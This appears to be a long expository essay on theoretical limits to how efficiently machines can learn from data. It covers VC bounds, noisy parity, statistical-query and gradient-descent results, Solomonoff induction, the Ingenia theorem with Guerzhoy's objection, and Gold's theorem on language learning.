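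The number of examples required depends on how varied the class is. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number d such that, for some set of d inputs, the class contains a function for every one of the 2^d possible labellings. *An Approach to One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (2017) gives the resulting lower bound. To learn with high confidence, every learner needs at least

(d − 1)/(32ε)

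examples. For d = 1,000 and a permitted error of 1 per cent, that is about 3,100.

The bound holds for the worst distribution of inputs, and *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a similar bound using a specific hard distribution. Suppose one input turns up 92 per cent of the time and 999 others share the remaining 8 per cent equally. Among 3,100 examples, about 250 will be rare inputs, so the learner never sees at least 750 of them. The class allows any labels for those unseen inputs, so the learner must guess and gets about half of them wrong. This makes its overall error about 3 per cent, three times what the definition permits.

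For the parity puzzle, d is 100. In the 100 rows that contain a single 1, each label depends on a different position, so any labelling is possible. With ε at 1 per cent, the formula gives a minimum of 309 examples. Gaussian elimination needed only about 110 because the rows were uniformly random, whereas the formula's minimum applies to the worst distribution. If position 57 almost always held a 0, for example, the learner would need many more rows to find out whether it belonged to the subset.

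The lower bound can be matched to within a constant factor. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) credits Steve Hanneke with finding such a learner in 2016. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) studies a model where the learner may also ask for information about inputs it chooses, and proves that it still needs at least (d − 1)/9 examples and questions in total, which is 111 for d = 1,000. This bound doesn't rise as the permitted error falls, so it doesn't rule out saving a lot of data with well-chosen questions.

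None of this sets a minimum amount of data for learning language. The VC bound applies to a learner that must cope with every function in its class and every distribution of inputs, while a language model has to cope only with text that people write. The largest models in the experiments by Kim and colleagues had seven parameters for every token of text and still predicted new text well. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, note that a network with so many parameters typically has many settings that fit its training data perfectly, most of which would predict new data very badly. Training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, tends to reach settings that predict better. The number of examples a network needs depends on which settings its training favors as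 well as on the range of functions it could represent.

### Enough data but no fast way to use it

A learner with unlimited time would often need surprisingly few examples. Servedio shows that if a learner can always find a rule in the class that fits all its examples, then

(1/ε) × (ln H + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough, where H is the number of functions in the class. A rule with an error above ε has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of fitting m random examples, so with enough examples all the bad rules together are unlikely to produce a single survivor. For the parity puzzle, with ε and δ both at 1 per cent, this comes to about 7,400 examples from any distribution. The number grows with ln H, which is proportional to the length of a description that picks out one function. Even the class of all functions that a reasonably small circuit can compute needs only a moderate number of examples, but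 finding a rule that fits them may take far too long.

Cryptography provides functions that probably have no fast learner. A pseudorandom function uses a short secret key, and no fast program without the key can tell its outputs from coin tosses. Fewer than 150 one-bit outputs are enough to identify a 128-bit key, but a computer testing 10^18 keys a second would take about 10 trillion years to try every possible key. A fast learner that predicted new outputs better than chance could tell them from coin tosses, so it would break the cryptography. Giving the learner more examples would not help. Michael Kearns and Valiant developed the first results of this kind. Abbe and colleagues state the general conclusion that no efficient learner can learn every quickly computable function if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

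Noise may have the same effect on the parity puzzle. Suppose each label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A label then conveys only about 0.53 bits, so the learner needs at least 190 examples, and 300 are almost always enough. The right subset would disagree with about 30 of the 300 labels. A wrong subset would typically disagree with about 150, and none of the 10^30 wrong subsets is likely to come close to 30.

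Gaussian elimination no longer works directly, because one wrong label can spoil the whole solution. With 100 positions, a computer can still find the answer by picking 100 examples at random, solving them as if all their labels were correct, checking the result against the remaining examples, and repeating until a result passes. About one attempt in 38,000 uses only correct labels. With 1,000 positions, the chance falls to one in 6 × 10^45.

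The best-known improvement, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, adds together examples that agree on a block of positions, so the block cancels out. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) describes the resulting algorithm as subexponential, which is faster than trying every subset but still too slow for large puzzles. The algorithm also needs a huge number of examples, because it has to find many that match. So a learner may need a lot of data only because its computing time is limited, even when a small sample is enough to determine the answer.

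If the subset is known to contain only k of n positions, there are fewer possibilities to try, but every known algorithm still has a running time whose exponent grows in proportion to k. The best algorithm cited in *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) takes time n^(ck), where c is a constant below 1.

### Hardness that nobody has proved

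These computational limits rest on assumptions. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that the noisy parity puzzle has no fast solution. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) proves that a different learning problem is hard by assuming that noisy parity is. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call the assumption that noisy parity is hard foundational in cryptography. They say it is a central open question whether typical cases of noisy parity must be hard if the worst cases of some other problem are.

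Years of failed attempts to solve a problem quickly are evidence that it is hard, but that evidence can mislead. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was about puzzles with n yes-or-no variables and many conditions, each involving three of the variables. It held that the time needed to decide whether any assignment meets all the conditions must grow exponentially with n in the worst case. Computer scientists had derived many other hardness results from it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, a result Cook (2026) sums up in the title *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input, and there is also a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

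The refutation does not make cryptography impossible, because an algorithm of this kind can still take longer than polynomial time. But a month later, Anthropic also found a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which relies on problems related to noisy parity. Experts told NPR that the attack poses no immediate risk and may never be usable, though one researcher called it a theoretical surprise (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). A similar discovery could overturn any barrier to learning that depends on such problems being hard.

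Some apparent limits rest only on a lack of progress, without even a strong assumption to support them. One of Valiant's 1984 problems is to learn a rule that applies when at least one of k combinations of conditions holds. Servedio reports that for a fixed k, nobody has substantially improved on the original method, whose running time is n^O(k) for n attributes. The known information limits do not rule out a much faster method.

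### Learners that see only averages

Proofs about a restricted class of methods need no such assumptions. In 1998 Kearns studied learners that use averages over all the data instead of individual examples. One such average is how often the label is 1 when positions 3 and 8 both hold a 1. Each request for an average is called a statistical query, and the answer may be wrong by up to a small tolerance, τ. Kearns proved that the number of queries any such learner needs to solve the worst case of the parity puzzle grows exponentially with the number of positions, even when every label is correct.

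Averages contain so little information because a nearly correct guess is no more accurate than any other wrong guess. Any two different subsets give the same label on exactly half of all rows, so a learner that has 99 positions right and one wrong predicts no better than chance.

The squares of any one query's correlations with all 2^100 parity functions add up to at most 1, so the correlation can be larger than τ for at most 1/τ² of the functions. For every other parity function, the learner may get the same answer as it would from coin-toss labels. With τ at 0.001, roughly the accuracy of an average over a million examples, one query can test at most a million of the roughly 10^30 functions. Finding the right one can therefore take about 10^24 queries, while Gaussian elimination needs 110 examples and a million steps.

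Gradient descent resembles a statistical-query learner because it averages the corrections suggested by many examples. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) cites a proof that a network's average correction is almost the same whichever parity function produced the labels. But Kearns's theorem does not settle what happens to real networks. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out that the theorem lets an adversary choose the errors in the averages. They also note that it shows only that each learner fails on some parity function, whereas ordinary networks fail even on the simplest one, which counts every position.

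Shoshani and Shamir closed both gaps for one simple kind of network. It has a single layer of standard units between input and output, starts from random parameters and trains by gradient descent with a little random noise. They proved that for any large hidden subset, the network's predictions stay almost uncorrelated with the labels unless the number of steps or the size of the network is exponential in the size of the subset. Such a network could represent the 100-position rule exactly with 101 units, but training fails to find the right parameters because the useful part of each correction is so small that the parameters change mostly at random.

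The proof's constants are loose. For 1,000 units, 3,000 positions and a million steps, it applies only to hidden subsets of roughly 2,000 positions or more, though in practice training fails on much smaller ones. The result also depends on the design of the network. Any such result must, because a program written to output one particular function "learns" that function without data. Shoshani and Shamir cite earlier work in which networks with unusual units and whole-number starting parameters made some progress on parity.

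### When gradient descent can imitate any learner

A neural network trained by gradient descent can solve the puzzle if its starting parameters are carefully designed. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that with such a start, stochastic gradient descent that adjusts the parameters after each example can learn anything that some efficient program can learn from examples. Some parts of the network serve as memory and others as a processor, so the training steps store the examples and then carry out the program's calculations. For parity, the network in effect runs Gaussian elimination.

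One designed starting network can serve for every task that some program could learn within a fixed budget of time and examples, so the network does not need to contain the answer. The construction also tolerates small errors in the parameters. Nobody would train a model this way, because running the learning program directly would be far easier. But as Abbe and Sandon conclude, a proof that deep learning cannot learn something must further restrict the network or its training.

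They also proved a limit for gradient descent that averages over all possible examples at each step. For all sufficiently large n, this method fails to learn parity on n positions with a network of moderate size and fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, whatever the starting parameters. The proof requires a little noise in the corrections, but its variance can be as small as 2^(−n/10). At n = 1,000, these bounds would be about 10^30 steps and a variance of about 10^−30. Label errors that small would not affect Gaussian elimination. Gradient descent fails here because averaging mixes together information that separate examples would have revealed.

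Parities are much easier to learn when the hidden subset is small. Abbe and Sandon's general bound depends on how well one possible target function predicts another, on average. For parities of k positions, this measure is about 1 divided by the number of possible subsets. Among 100 positions, there are 161,700 subsets of three but about 10^29 of fifty. Under their conditions, full gradient descent can efficiently learn a random parity of k positions only if k stays constant as the total number of positions, n, grows.

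Most training uses batches between these extremes of one example and all possible examples. Abbe and colleagues found that what a network can learn then depends on the batch size and on how precisely the computer records each correction. If the computer rounds corrections to multiples of 1/1,024, a suitably designed network trained on batches of fewer than 128 examples can imitate any learner. With batches of many millions, no network can do more than a statistical-query learner. The theory doesn't settle what happens between those sizes. With enough precision, even gradient descent that reuses one fixed set of examples can imitate any learner that works from those examples.

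Parity is also an unusual task because partial knowledge of the rule doesn't improve predictions. In language, knowing only which words tend to follow the last one makes predictions much better than chance, so training can improve a model a little at a time. Any parts of language or reasoning that work like a large parity function could not be learned from averages, but nobody has shown that much of either works this way. The theorem would matter more for tasks such as breaking a code, where a nearly correct answer is useless.

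### Averaging over all possible worlds

People sometimes cite the "no free lunch" theorem as proof that general-purpose learning is impossible. David Wolpert published the best-known version in 1996. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, summarise it as equal performance by all learning algorithms under a uniform distribution over problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version as a formula. Suppose there are finitely many inputs and k possible labels, and nature picks the target function uniformly at random from all possible functions. Then every learner has the same expected error on inputs it has not seen:

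(k − 1)/k

With two possible labels, a learner's average error on unseen rows is one half. For example, there are eight possible rows of three bits and 2^8 = 256 ways to label them. After a learner has seen seven labels, exactly two of these labelings still fit, and they disagree about the eighth row. Both are equally likely, so every learner is wrong about that row half the time on average.

The theorem is correct, but its premise already contains its conclusion. Picking a function uniformly at random is the same as tossing a fair coin for every label, so the labels already seen have no connection with the rest. Servedio notes that nobody could learn to predict such labels, so people would do no better than machines.

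Our world has patterns. If text were a uniformly random sequence of GPT-2 tokens, no model could achieve an expected loss below 10.8, but ordinary models reach losses of 2 to 4. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible worlds, almost all of which have no patterns, so it gives no information about how fast a learner can improve in a world that has them. The theorem does show that a learner needs some inductive bias, but that bias may not have to be very strong. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that a preference for simple explanations is enough to learn from data that have simple explanations.

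### Solomonoff's bound

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff devised an ideal learner that considers every computer program that could generate the data. It gives a program of K bits a starting weight of about 2^(−K), then shifts weight towards programs that predict well. The length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data is its Kolmogorov complexity, so the method favours explanations of low complexity.

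Its guarantee takes three steps to derive:

1. Suppose a program of K bits computes the true probabilities of whatever comes next.
2. Solomonoff's learner gives that program a weight of 2^(−K), so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence is at least 2^(−K) times the true one.
3. Taking logarithms, its total loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by at most K bits, however long the sequence is.

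If the program has 1,000 bits, the learner loses at most 1,000 bits in total by not knowing it in advance. Over a billion tokens, that is a millionth of a bit per token. The guarantee assumes only that some program describes the source. The bound depends on the programming language used to measure the program's length, but changing the language adds at most the fixed length of a translator.

No one can run Solomonoff's method, because it would need to know which programs eventually produce an output, and no program can work that out in every case. Even with a time limit on each program, there would be 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits to try. A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key has a short program, so Solomonoff's learner would soon predict it almost perfectly, while every feasible learner would probably still be guessing. Solomonoff's bound therefore rules out a large information limit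 for any source with a short program, but it doesn't provide a practical way to learn that source.

Current language models behave differently from this ideal. By the Chinchilla formula with corrected constants, a model of unlimited size trained in one pass over 1.4 trillion fresh tokens would have a total loss about 2.4 × 10^11 bits, or 30 gigabytes, above the irreducible loss. This excess would keep growing with more text. Solomonoff's learner would have a smaller excess if a program shorter than 30 gigabytes could predict text with only the formula's irreducible loss. Nobody knows how long such a program would have to be, because it would need to include whatever arbitrary facts the text contains.

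### Facts that have to be observed

An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's telephone number, cannot be predicted from anything else. No learner can work it out, whatever its architecture, objective or amount of computation, so somebody or something has to observe it. This information limit applies to people, Solomonoff's ideal learner and every future machine.

The minimum amount of text needed to learn a body of facts depends on how much information each token carries. Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 nats per token is about 2.8 bits, so a token of ordinary text conveys roughly 3 bits to a reader who already knows the language well. If the facts contain 10^11 unpredictable bits, a learner needs at least about 3 × 10^10 tokens to acquire them. That many bits could record the birth dates of about 6.6 billion people, if each date were equally likely to fall on any day in a given century.

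Real text would fall well short of this ideal. Much of what makes a token unpredictable is the author's choice of words rather than a fact, and popular facts appear repeatedly. Rare facts are also a problem, as in the VC bound's hard distribution. If a fact appears once in a trillion tokens, a learner reading at random will need about a trillion tokens to find it, although one that knows where to look could read a single page. A compact table, however, can convey more than 3 bits per token.

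Even so, a minimum of this size would not explain how much data developers use now. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 1,000 times the minimum of 3 × 10^10. If the useful facts held 100 times as many bits, the minimum would still be a tenth of its training data.

How much of language is arbitrary depends on what the learner is supposed to know. Vocabulary is largely arbitrary, because nothing about a dog makes "dog" the right word for it. But matching 50,000 words to 50,000 meanings that the learner already understands takes only about 700,000 bits of information, which about 240,000 tokens could convey. Learning the meanings takes more. Grammar has arbitrary parts too, such as irregular verbs, but one rule covers a vast number of sentences. Arithmetic is almost entirely structure, since a few rules determine the answer to every sum.

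Encyclopaedic knowledge probably accounts for most of the arbitrary bits, and general competence seems to need far fewer. Someone who has taken in 200 million words by age 18 can have learned at most about a billion bits of arbitrary fact from them. A system that can look up facts as needed, as people do, doesn't need to observe them all during training.

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, similarly distinguishes form from content. Synthetic text can give a model more examples of how to write a summary, but it can't supply new facts to summarise, which have to keep coming from people. Rogers therefore thinks games are a poor analogy for language. AlphaZero could learn chess by playing against itself because the rules determine which moves win, so computation could replace human games. Self-play can't reveal facts such as who attended a meeting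 last Tuesday.

Reed (2026) extends the point from facts to skills in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He argues that for most economically important tasks, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work, and that even an enormous gain in sample efficiency is useless without the relevant data. One of his examples is the board game Dominion, which Claude plays poorly despite all the strategy advice online. That example is weak evidence of an information limit, because a learner can practise a board game from its rules alone.

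His argument is stronger for markets. Customers may reveal their preferences only when somebody offers them a product, so a simulation cannot determine in advance what they will buy. A more efficient learner would still need evidence from real customers, but it might learn from ten of them what a less efficient one learns from ten thousand.

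## A claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned

The proved limits on learning concern parity functions, ciphers and arbitrary facts, none of which is much like human thought. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved a much broader limit, that no practical method can learn to behave like a person from examples of what people do. If their Ingenia theorem means what they say, no improvement in training methods could produce a human-like system.

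Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is a form of computation. They want researchers to use computer science to build theories of the mind, as many did in the 1970s and 1980s. But they object to concluding that engineers will soon build a machine that thinks, because a task can be possible in principle and still take more time than anyone has.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

In the paper, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a system that behaves like a person. Ingenia can collect any number of examples, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They made these conditions generous on purpose, reasoning that if the task is infeasible for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers, who have to work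 with messy text from the web.

In the formal version, AI-by-Learning, each situation s is a string of n bits and each behaviour is another string of bits. D is the distribution from which Ingenia's examples come. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

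The left side is the probability that the program responds in a human-like way to a random situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is how often random guessing would succeed, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat random guessing.

The margin only has to be "non-negligible", meaning that for large n it stays above 1/n^d for some fixed d. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and the margin is 1/n². For situations of 1,000 bits, the program would have to be right 50.0001 per cent of the time. Ingenia's method can fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success is also non-negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that no tractable method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, can do even this well.

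### The reduction

Their proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve one problem could use the solution to solve another. Multiplication reduces to squaring, for example, because

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4

Anyone with a machine that squares numbers quickly can therefore multiply quickly too. So if fast multiplication were impossible, fast squaring would be too.

Van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit. One of two statements about the source is guaranteed to be true:

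1. Some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x.
2. No program of at most k bits predicts y correctly with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The problem is to find out which case holds. With n at 1,000 and δ at 0.5, the best short program in the second case has an advantage of at most about 3 in 10 billion over guessing. Although the two cases are very different, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

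Anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human response to it, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the method on examples from the source to obtain a program.
3. Test the program on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program, since the method may succeed only occasionally.
5. Answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it does not.

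If a perfect program exists, the method will eventually find one that beats chance, but it cannot find one if no short program does. Every step is fast, so a fast learner would provide a fast solution to an NP-hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learner exists. This follows only if NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

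The theorem concerns computing time, not data. As with ciphers, a moderate number of examples, here roughly proportional to k, would provide enough information to single out a good program, but finding it would be hard. Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would not rule out a learner that needed little data but an enormous amount of computation.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

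Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They extend this to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each must also cope with an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building a mind in pieces would not help. If engineers could feasibly make the pieces and join them, they could feasibly make the whole, which the theorem is supposed to rule out.

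Van Rooij and colleagues also answer the objection that AI already works. Every existing system came from a method that finished in a reasonable time, so by their theorem none of those methods can have solved the problem. In their view, the systems must therefore behave differently from people in a vast number of situations, and anyone who finds one very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They cite studies in which an apparent likeness disappeared under stricter tests.

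Those failures are real, but a system can differ from people and still do far better than chance, which is all the formal task requires. Predicting the next word of a text is a small version of that task, in which the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the word the writer chose. With tens of thousands of possible tokens, Chinchilla typically gives the right one a probability of about 1 in 7.

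This success does not refute the theorem, because "non-negligible" describes what happens as situations grow without limit, and no result at one size can settle that. But the theorem cannot support a forecast either. People deal with situations of limited size, and the theorem does not estimate how hard learning is at that size, or what engineers can do in a few decades.

### Guerzhoy's objection

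The main published reply is *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), by Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto. Guerzhoy points out that the original paper uses the symbol D with two meanings. D is the distribution of human behaviour when the paper introduces Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a fast program could draw examples.

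The reduction works only with the second meaning. Its first step gives the learner whatever source the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, and that source need not be related to human behaviour. A method that learned human behaviour perfectly but failed on most other sources would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not contradict Hirahara's result.

The paper's appendix avoids this gap by requiring the learner to succeed on every distribution. The proof is then valid, but the learner must be able to learn any efficient process from examples, including a cipher, which is much harder than learning to behave like a person. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have long known that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn, and cites Valiant's 1984 paper.

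Human behaviour and natural images both have a lot of structure, which rules out many of the distributions the proof allows. A learner can use this structure. A model of how people play chess, for instance, can take account of the rules, which exclude most conceivable moves.

To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no property of human behaviour, so the situations could be photographs and the responses their labels. The proof would then imply that learning to label ImageNet photographs is intractable, but a convolutional network learned to do it well in 2012.

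A defender of the proof could answer that the network somehow succeeded at an intractable task. Guerzhoy therefore adds a task that is certainly easy, deciding whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can learn this by averaging each image's pixels and finding the best cutoff. If the proof worked for human behaviour, it would also show that this task was intractable.

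Guerzhoy compares the mistake to confusing a hard problem with one easy case of it. The yes-or-no puzzles in the Exponential Time Hypothesis are a form of the satisfiability problem, SAT, which is NP-hard in general. In the special case called 2-SAT, each condition involves only two variables. For example, "A or B" means that if A is false then B is true, and if B is false then A is true. The puzzle has no solution only if, for some variable, assuming it is true implies that it is false, and assuming it is false implies that it is true. A program can check this quickly, even for very large puzzles, by following chains of such rules from one variable to the next.

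Every 2-SAT puzzle is also a SAT puzzle, but the hardness of SAT does not make 2-SAT hard. In the same way, learning human behaviour is one case of learning from an arbitrary source, and the hardness of the general problem doesn't show whether this case is hard or easy.

The objection also undermines the argument that real engineers face a task at least as hard as Ingenia's. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but having to succeed on every possible source makes it harder, so the real task could be easier overall.

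In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger SE Gyges also argues that the paper ignores the structure of behaviour, and compares its argument to creationist claims that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. Gyges takes the paper's core claim to be that a 15-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations, too many for any learner to handle. Gyges replies that a phone's autocorrect also has far more possibilities than it could check, and works because it doesn't check them all. This is a good answer to the claim that a large number of possibilities makes learning infeasible. But it doesn't address the formal proof, which rests on Hirahara's result and not on the size of that number.

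### Why the proof is hard to repair

Guerzhoy thinks someone could try to prove a version of the theorem that really is about human behaviour, but sees several obstacles. The most basic is that nobody has a mathematical definition of human behaviour. A reduction would have to turn each instance of a known hard problem into a set of things people might plausibly do, and nobody can check that it does so without a definition. Guerzhoy says a proof that human behaviour is almost arbitrary would be highly interesting, but the paper doesn't contain one.

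If a precise definition picked out a single target, a program that already contained the right answer would count as a fast learner, because it could output the answer without looking at any data. The theorem would therefore have to cover a family of possible human behaviours, broad enough that no program could store the answer but narrow enough to exclude behaviour that no human would show.

Another approach would be to look for an unlearnable part of human behaviour. People can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so some of what they do may look arbitrary to an observer. Someone could encrypt messages by hand with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers, and no learner could predict the encrypted messages without seeing the pad. Guerzhoy regards this as unnatural and uninteresting. Another person couldn't predict the messages either, so a machine's failure to do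 so would not make it less human-like.

A behaviour that is hard to learn from examples may be learnable from complete data if its algorithm is public. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any file into a short code that looks random. Learning the function from files and their codes alone is probably infeasible, but if the training text includes a Python program for it, a learner can use the program. Records of people's intermediate steps might help in the same way. A successful proof would have to show that some part of human behaviour cannot be learned even from everything people write down, and that this part matters to whether a system is human-like.

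Inductive bias, the set of assumptions built into a learner, is a further obstacle to the proof. No learner does well on every possible problem, but its assumptions may suit some problems very well. Convolutional networks learn easily from photographs because their design suits the structure of images. Similarly, a learner with the right assumptions might quickly find a human-like program even if a blind search could be hopeless. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never discover the right assumptions for human-like AI, but nobody has proved that they can't.

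### What the theorem does establish

If thinking is computation and the brain does it in a reasonable time, then a fast process generates human behaviour. Someone who knows nothing else about that process has to allow for all fast processes, which is why Van Rooij and colleagues considered every distribution that is quick to sample from. The theorem shows that no practical learner is guaranteed to succeed on all of these distributions, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions.

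This is a good answer to the argument that machine learning must eventually reproduce human thought because thought is computation. Van Rooij and colleagues aimed the paper at claims that human-level AI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees with them that nobody has proved it is. Nor has anyone proved that learning from human data can produce a human-like system. But engineers only need a method that works on the behaviour people actually show, not a guarantee that covers every fast process, and they can test whether a method works by trying it.

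The paper also makes criticisms that do not depend on the theorem, such as that researchers mistake AI systems for explanations of the mind. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly criticises AI research for a history of confusing artefacts with theories of cognition, or even with minds. These criticisms would still apply even if human-like AI turned out to be easy to learn, because a system could behave exactly like a person and still explain little about how people think.

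Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms capable of human language. If producing such organisms is intractable on the assumption that P ≠ NP (that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly), then either the assumption is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the assumption.

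A third possibility is that a task could be intractable in the formal sense, within reach of evolution and still beyond any engineer. Intractability describes how fast the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and evolution had to solve the problem at only one size. It had a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years. It also had no fixed target to match, whereas Ingenia has to reproduce the behaviour of a species that already exists.

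Children are harder to reconcile with the conclusions van Rooij and colleagues draw. A child observes how people behave in many situations and learns to behave like them, using one brain for less than 20 years. Learning at human scale therefore can't require astronomical resources for every learner. Evolution gave the child a useful inductive bias, but the theorem allows Ingenia to use any method, including one with the same bias. The remaining difficulty is finding that bias, and the theorem includes no estimate of how long that would take.

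### Gold's theorem and the child's grammar

E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit* proved an earlier theorem that also seemed to show that children could not learn what they obviously do learn. Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. The learner knows that the target is one of a given class of languages, and it hears an endless series of correct sentences from the target, in any order, with every sentence appearing at least once. After each sentence the learner guesses the language, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on the right one and never changes its guess again. It has unlimited time and data.

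Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. (A finite language has a limited number of sentences.) The proof imagines an adversary who chooses the order of the sentences. Suppose the infinite language consists of a, aa, aaa and so on:

1. The adversary repeats "a" until the learner guesses that "a" is the only sentence. The learner must guess this eventually, because it could be true.
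2. The adversary then repeats "aa" until the learner guesses that the language is just "a" and "aa".
3. The adversary adds "aaa", and carries on in the same way forever.

The full series contains every sentence of the infinite language, so it is a fair presentation of that language, but the learner never settles on an answer. Guessing the infinite language early would not help, because if the target were finite, every sentence the learner saw would still fit the wrong guess. Gold showed that learners can learn much larger classes of languages if someone also tells them which strings are not sentences.

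Many linguists and psychologists took the theorem as proof that children are born with knowledge of grammar. They argued that children hear mostly correct sentences and that adults seldom correct their grammar in a useful way. The standard mathematical classes of grammar, even the simplest, include all the finite languages, so Gold's theorem implies that no learner could succeed under those conditions. Since children do succeed, they concluded that children must start with knowledge that rules out most grammars.

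Gold was more cautious and suggested three explanations. The class of possible human languages might be smaller than the models of the time implied, children might receive corrections in a form that researchers had not recognised, or the order in which children hear sentences might be restricted. Only the smaller class points towards inborn knowledge, and that knowledge need not be about grammar. The theorem requires the class to include every finite list of sentences, even a list of only seven, which nobody thinks could be a human language. A general preference for simple rules, or a limited memory, could also narrow the choice.

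The computer scientist James Horning had already replaced the adversary with random sampling in 1969. In his version, a grammar gives every sentence a probability, and the learner hears sentences drawn according to those probabilities. He showed that a standard type of these grammars can be learned from correct sentences alone. In this setting, the absence of a sentence is evidence against it. If a grammar gives "aa" a 10 per cent chance each time, the chance of hearing 100 sentences without it is about 1 in 38,000. A child who hears "went" hundreds of times and never hears "goed" has the same kind of evidence against "goed".

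Dana Angluin, also a computer scientist, showed in 1988 that drawing sentences at random removes Gold's obstacle if the probabilities come from a suitable family that a program can compute, but not if they can be completely arbitrary. As with the Ingenia theorem, what a learner can achieve depends on which distributions it has to handle. However, Angluin's learners have unlimited time, so her result does not remove the computational difficulty that Hirahara proved.

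In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan dropped the requirement to identify the language. The learner only has to produce new sentences that belong to it. They kept Gold's adversary and gave the learner no corrections, but proved that it can eventually produce only correct new sentences. This works for any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one, as long as each language contains infinitely many sentences. The learner can succeed by keeping to a safe part of the language, so it may never use the rest.

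## What it would take to show that a barrier exists

A proof of a fundamental barrier to sample efficiency would have to show that a real learner must fail at a real task, which neither Gold's theorem nor the Ingenia theorem does. To show this, a proof would have to meet six requirements.

### The requirements for a proof

The task and the source of the data both need precise definitions. "Learning English" becomes a mathematical task only when somebody states which text the learner gets, what it must then do and how often it may be wrong. The Ingenia theorem fails here because it draws a conclusion about people from a proof about arbitrary sources. A complete mathematical description of English is probably out of reach, but Guerzhoy allows that researchers could perhaps check the link between a theorem and real data by experiment. Cagnetta and colleagues did something similar when they predicted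 a scaling exponent from two measured statistics of Wikipedia. A proof of a lower bound could likewise rely only on measurable properties of text.

The proof must also state which learners it covers, because a limit on one technique often doesn't apply to others. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives an example from work on whether P equals NP. If every computer had a device that instantly answered one kind of hard question, P would equal NP with some such devices and not with others. So a proof technique that works equally well with any such device can't settle the question, but mathematicians can still look for other techniques. Similarly, the proof that learners fail on parity when they see only averages doesn't cover a learner that examines single rows.

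A bound on data means little unless it also specifies how much computation the learner may use, and whether rereading the text or writing new text from it counts as using more data. BBF, for example, learned Atari games from two hours of play but also trained on about 470 hours of replay.

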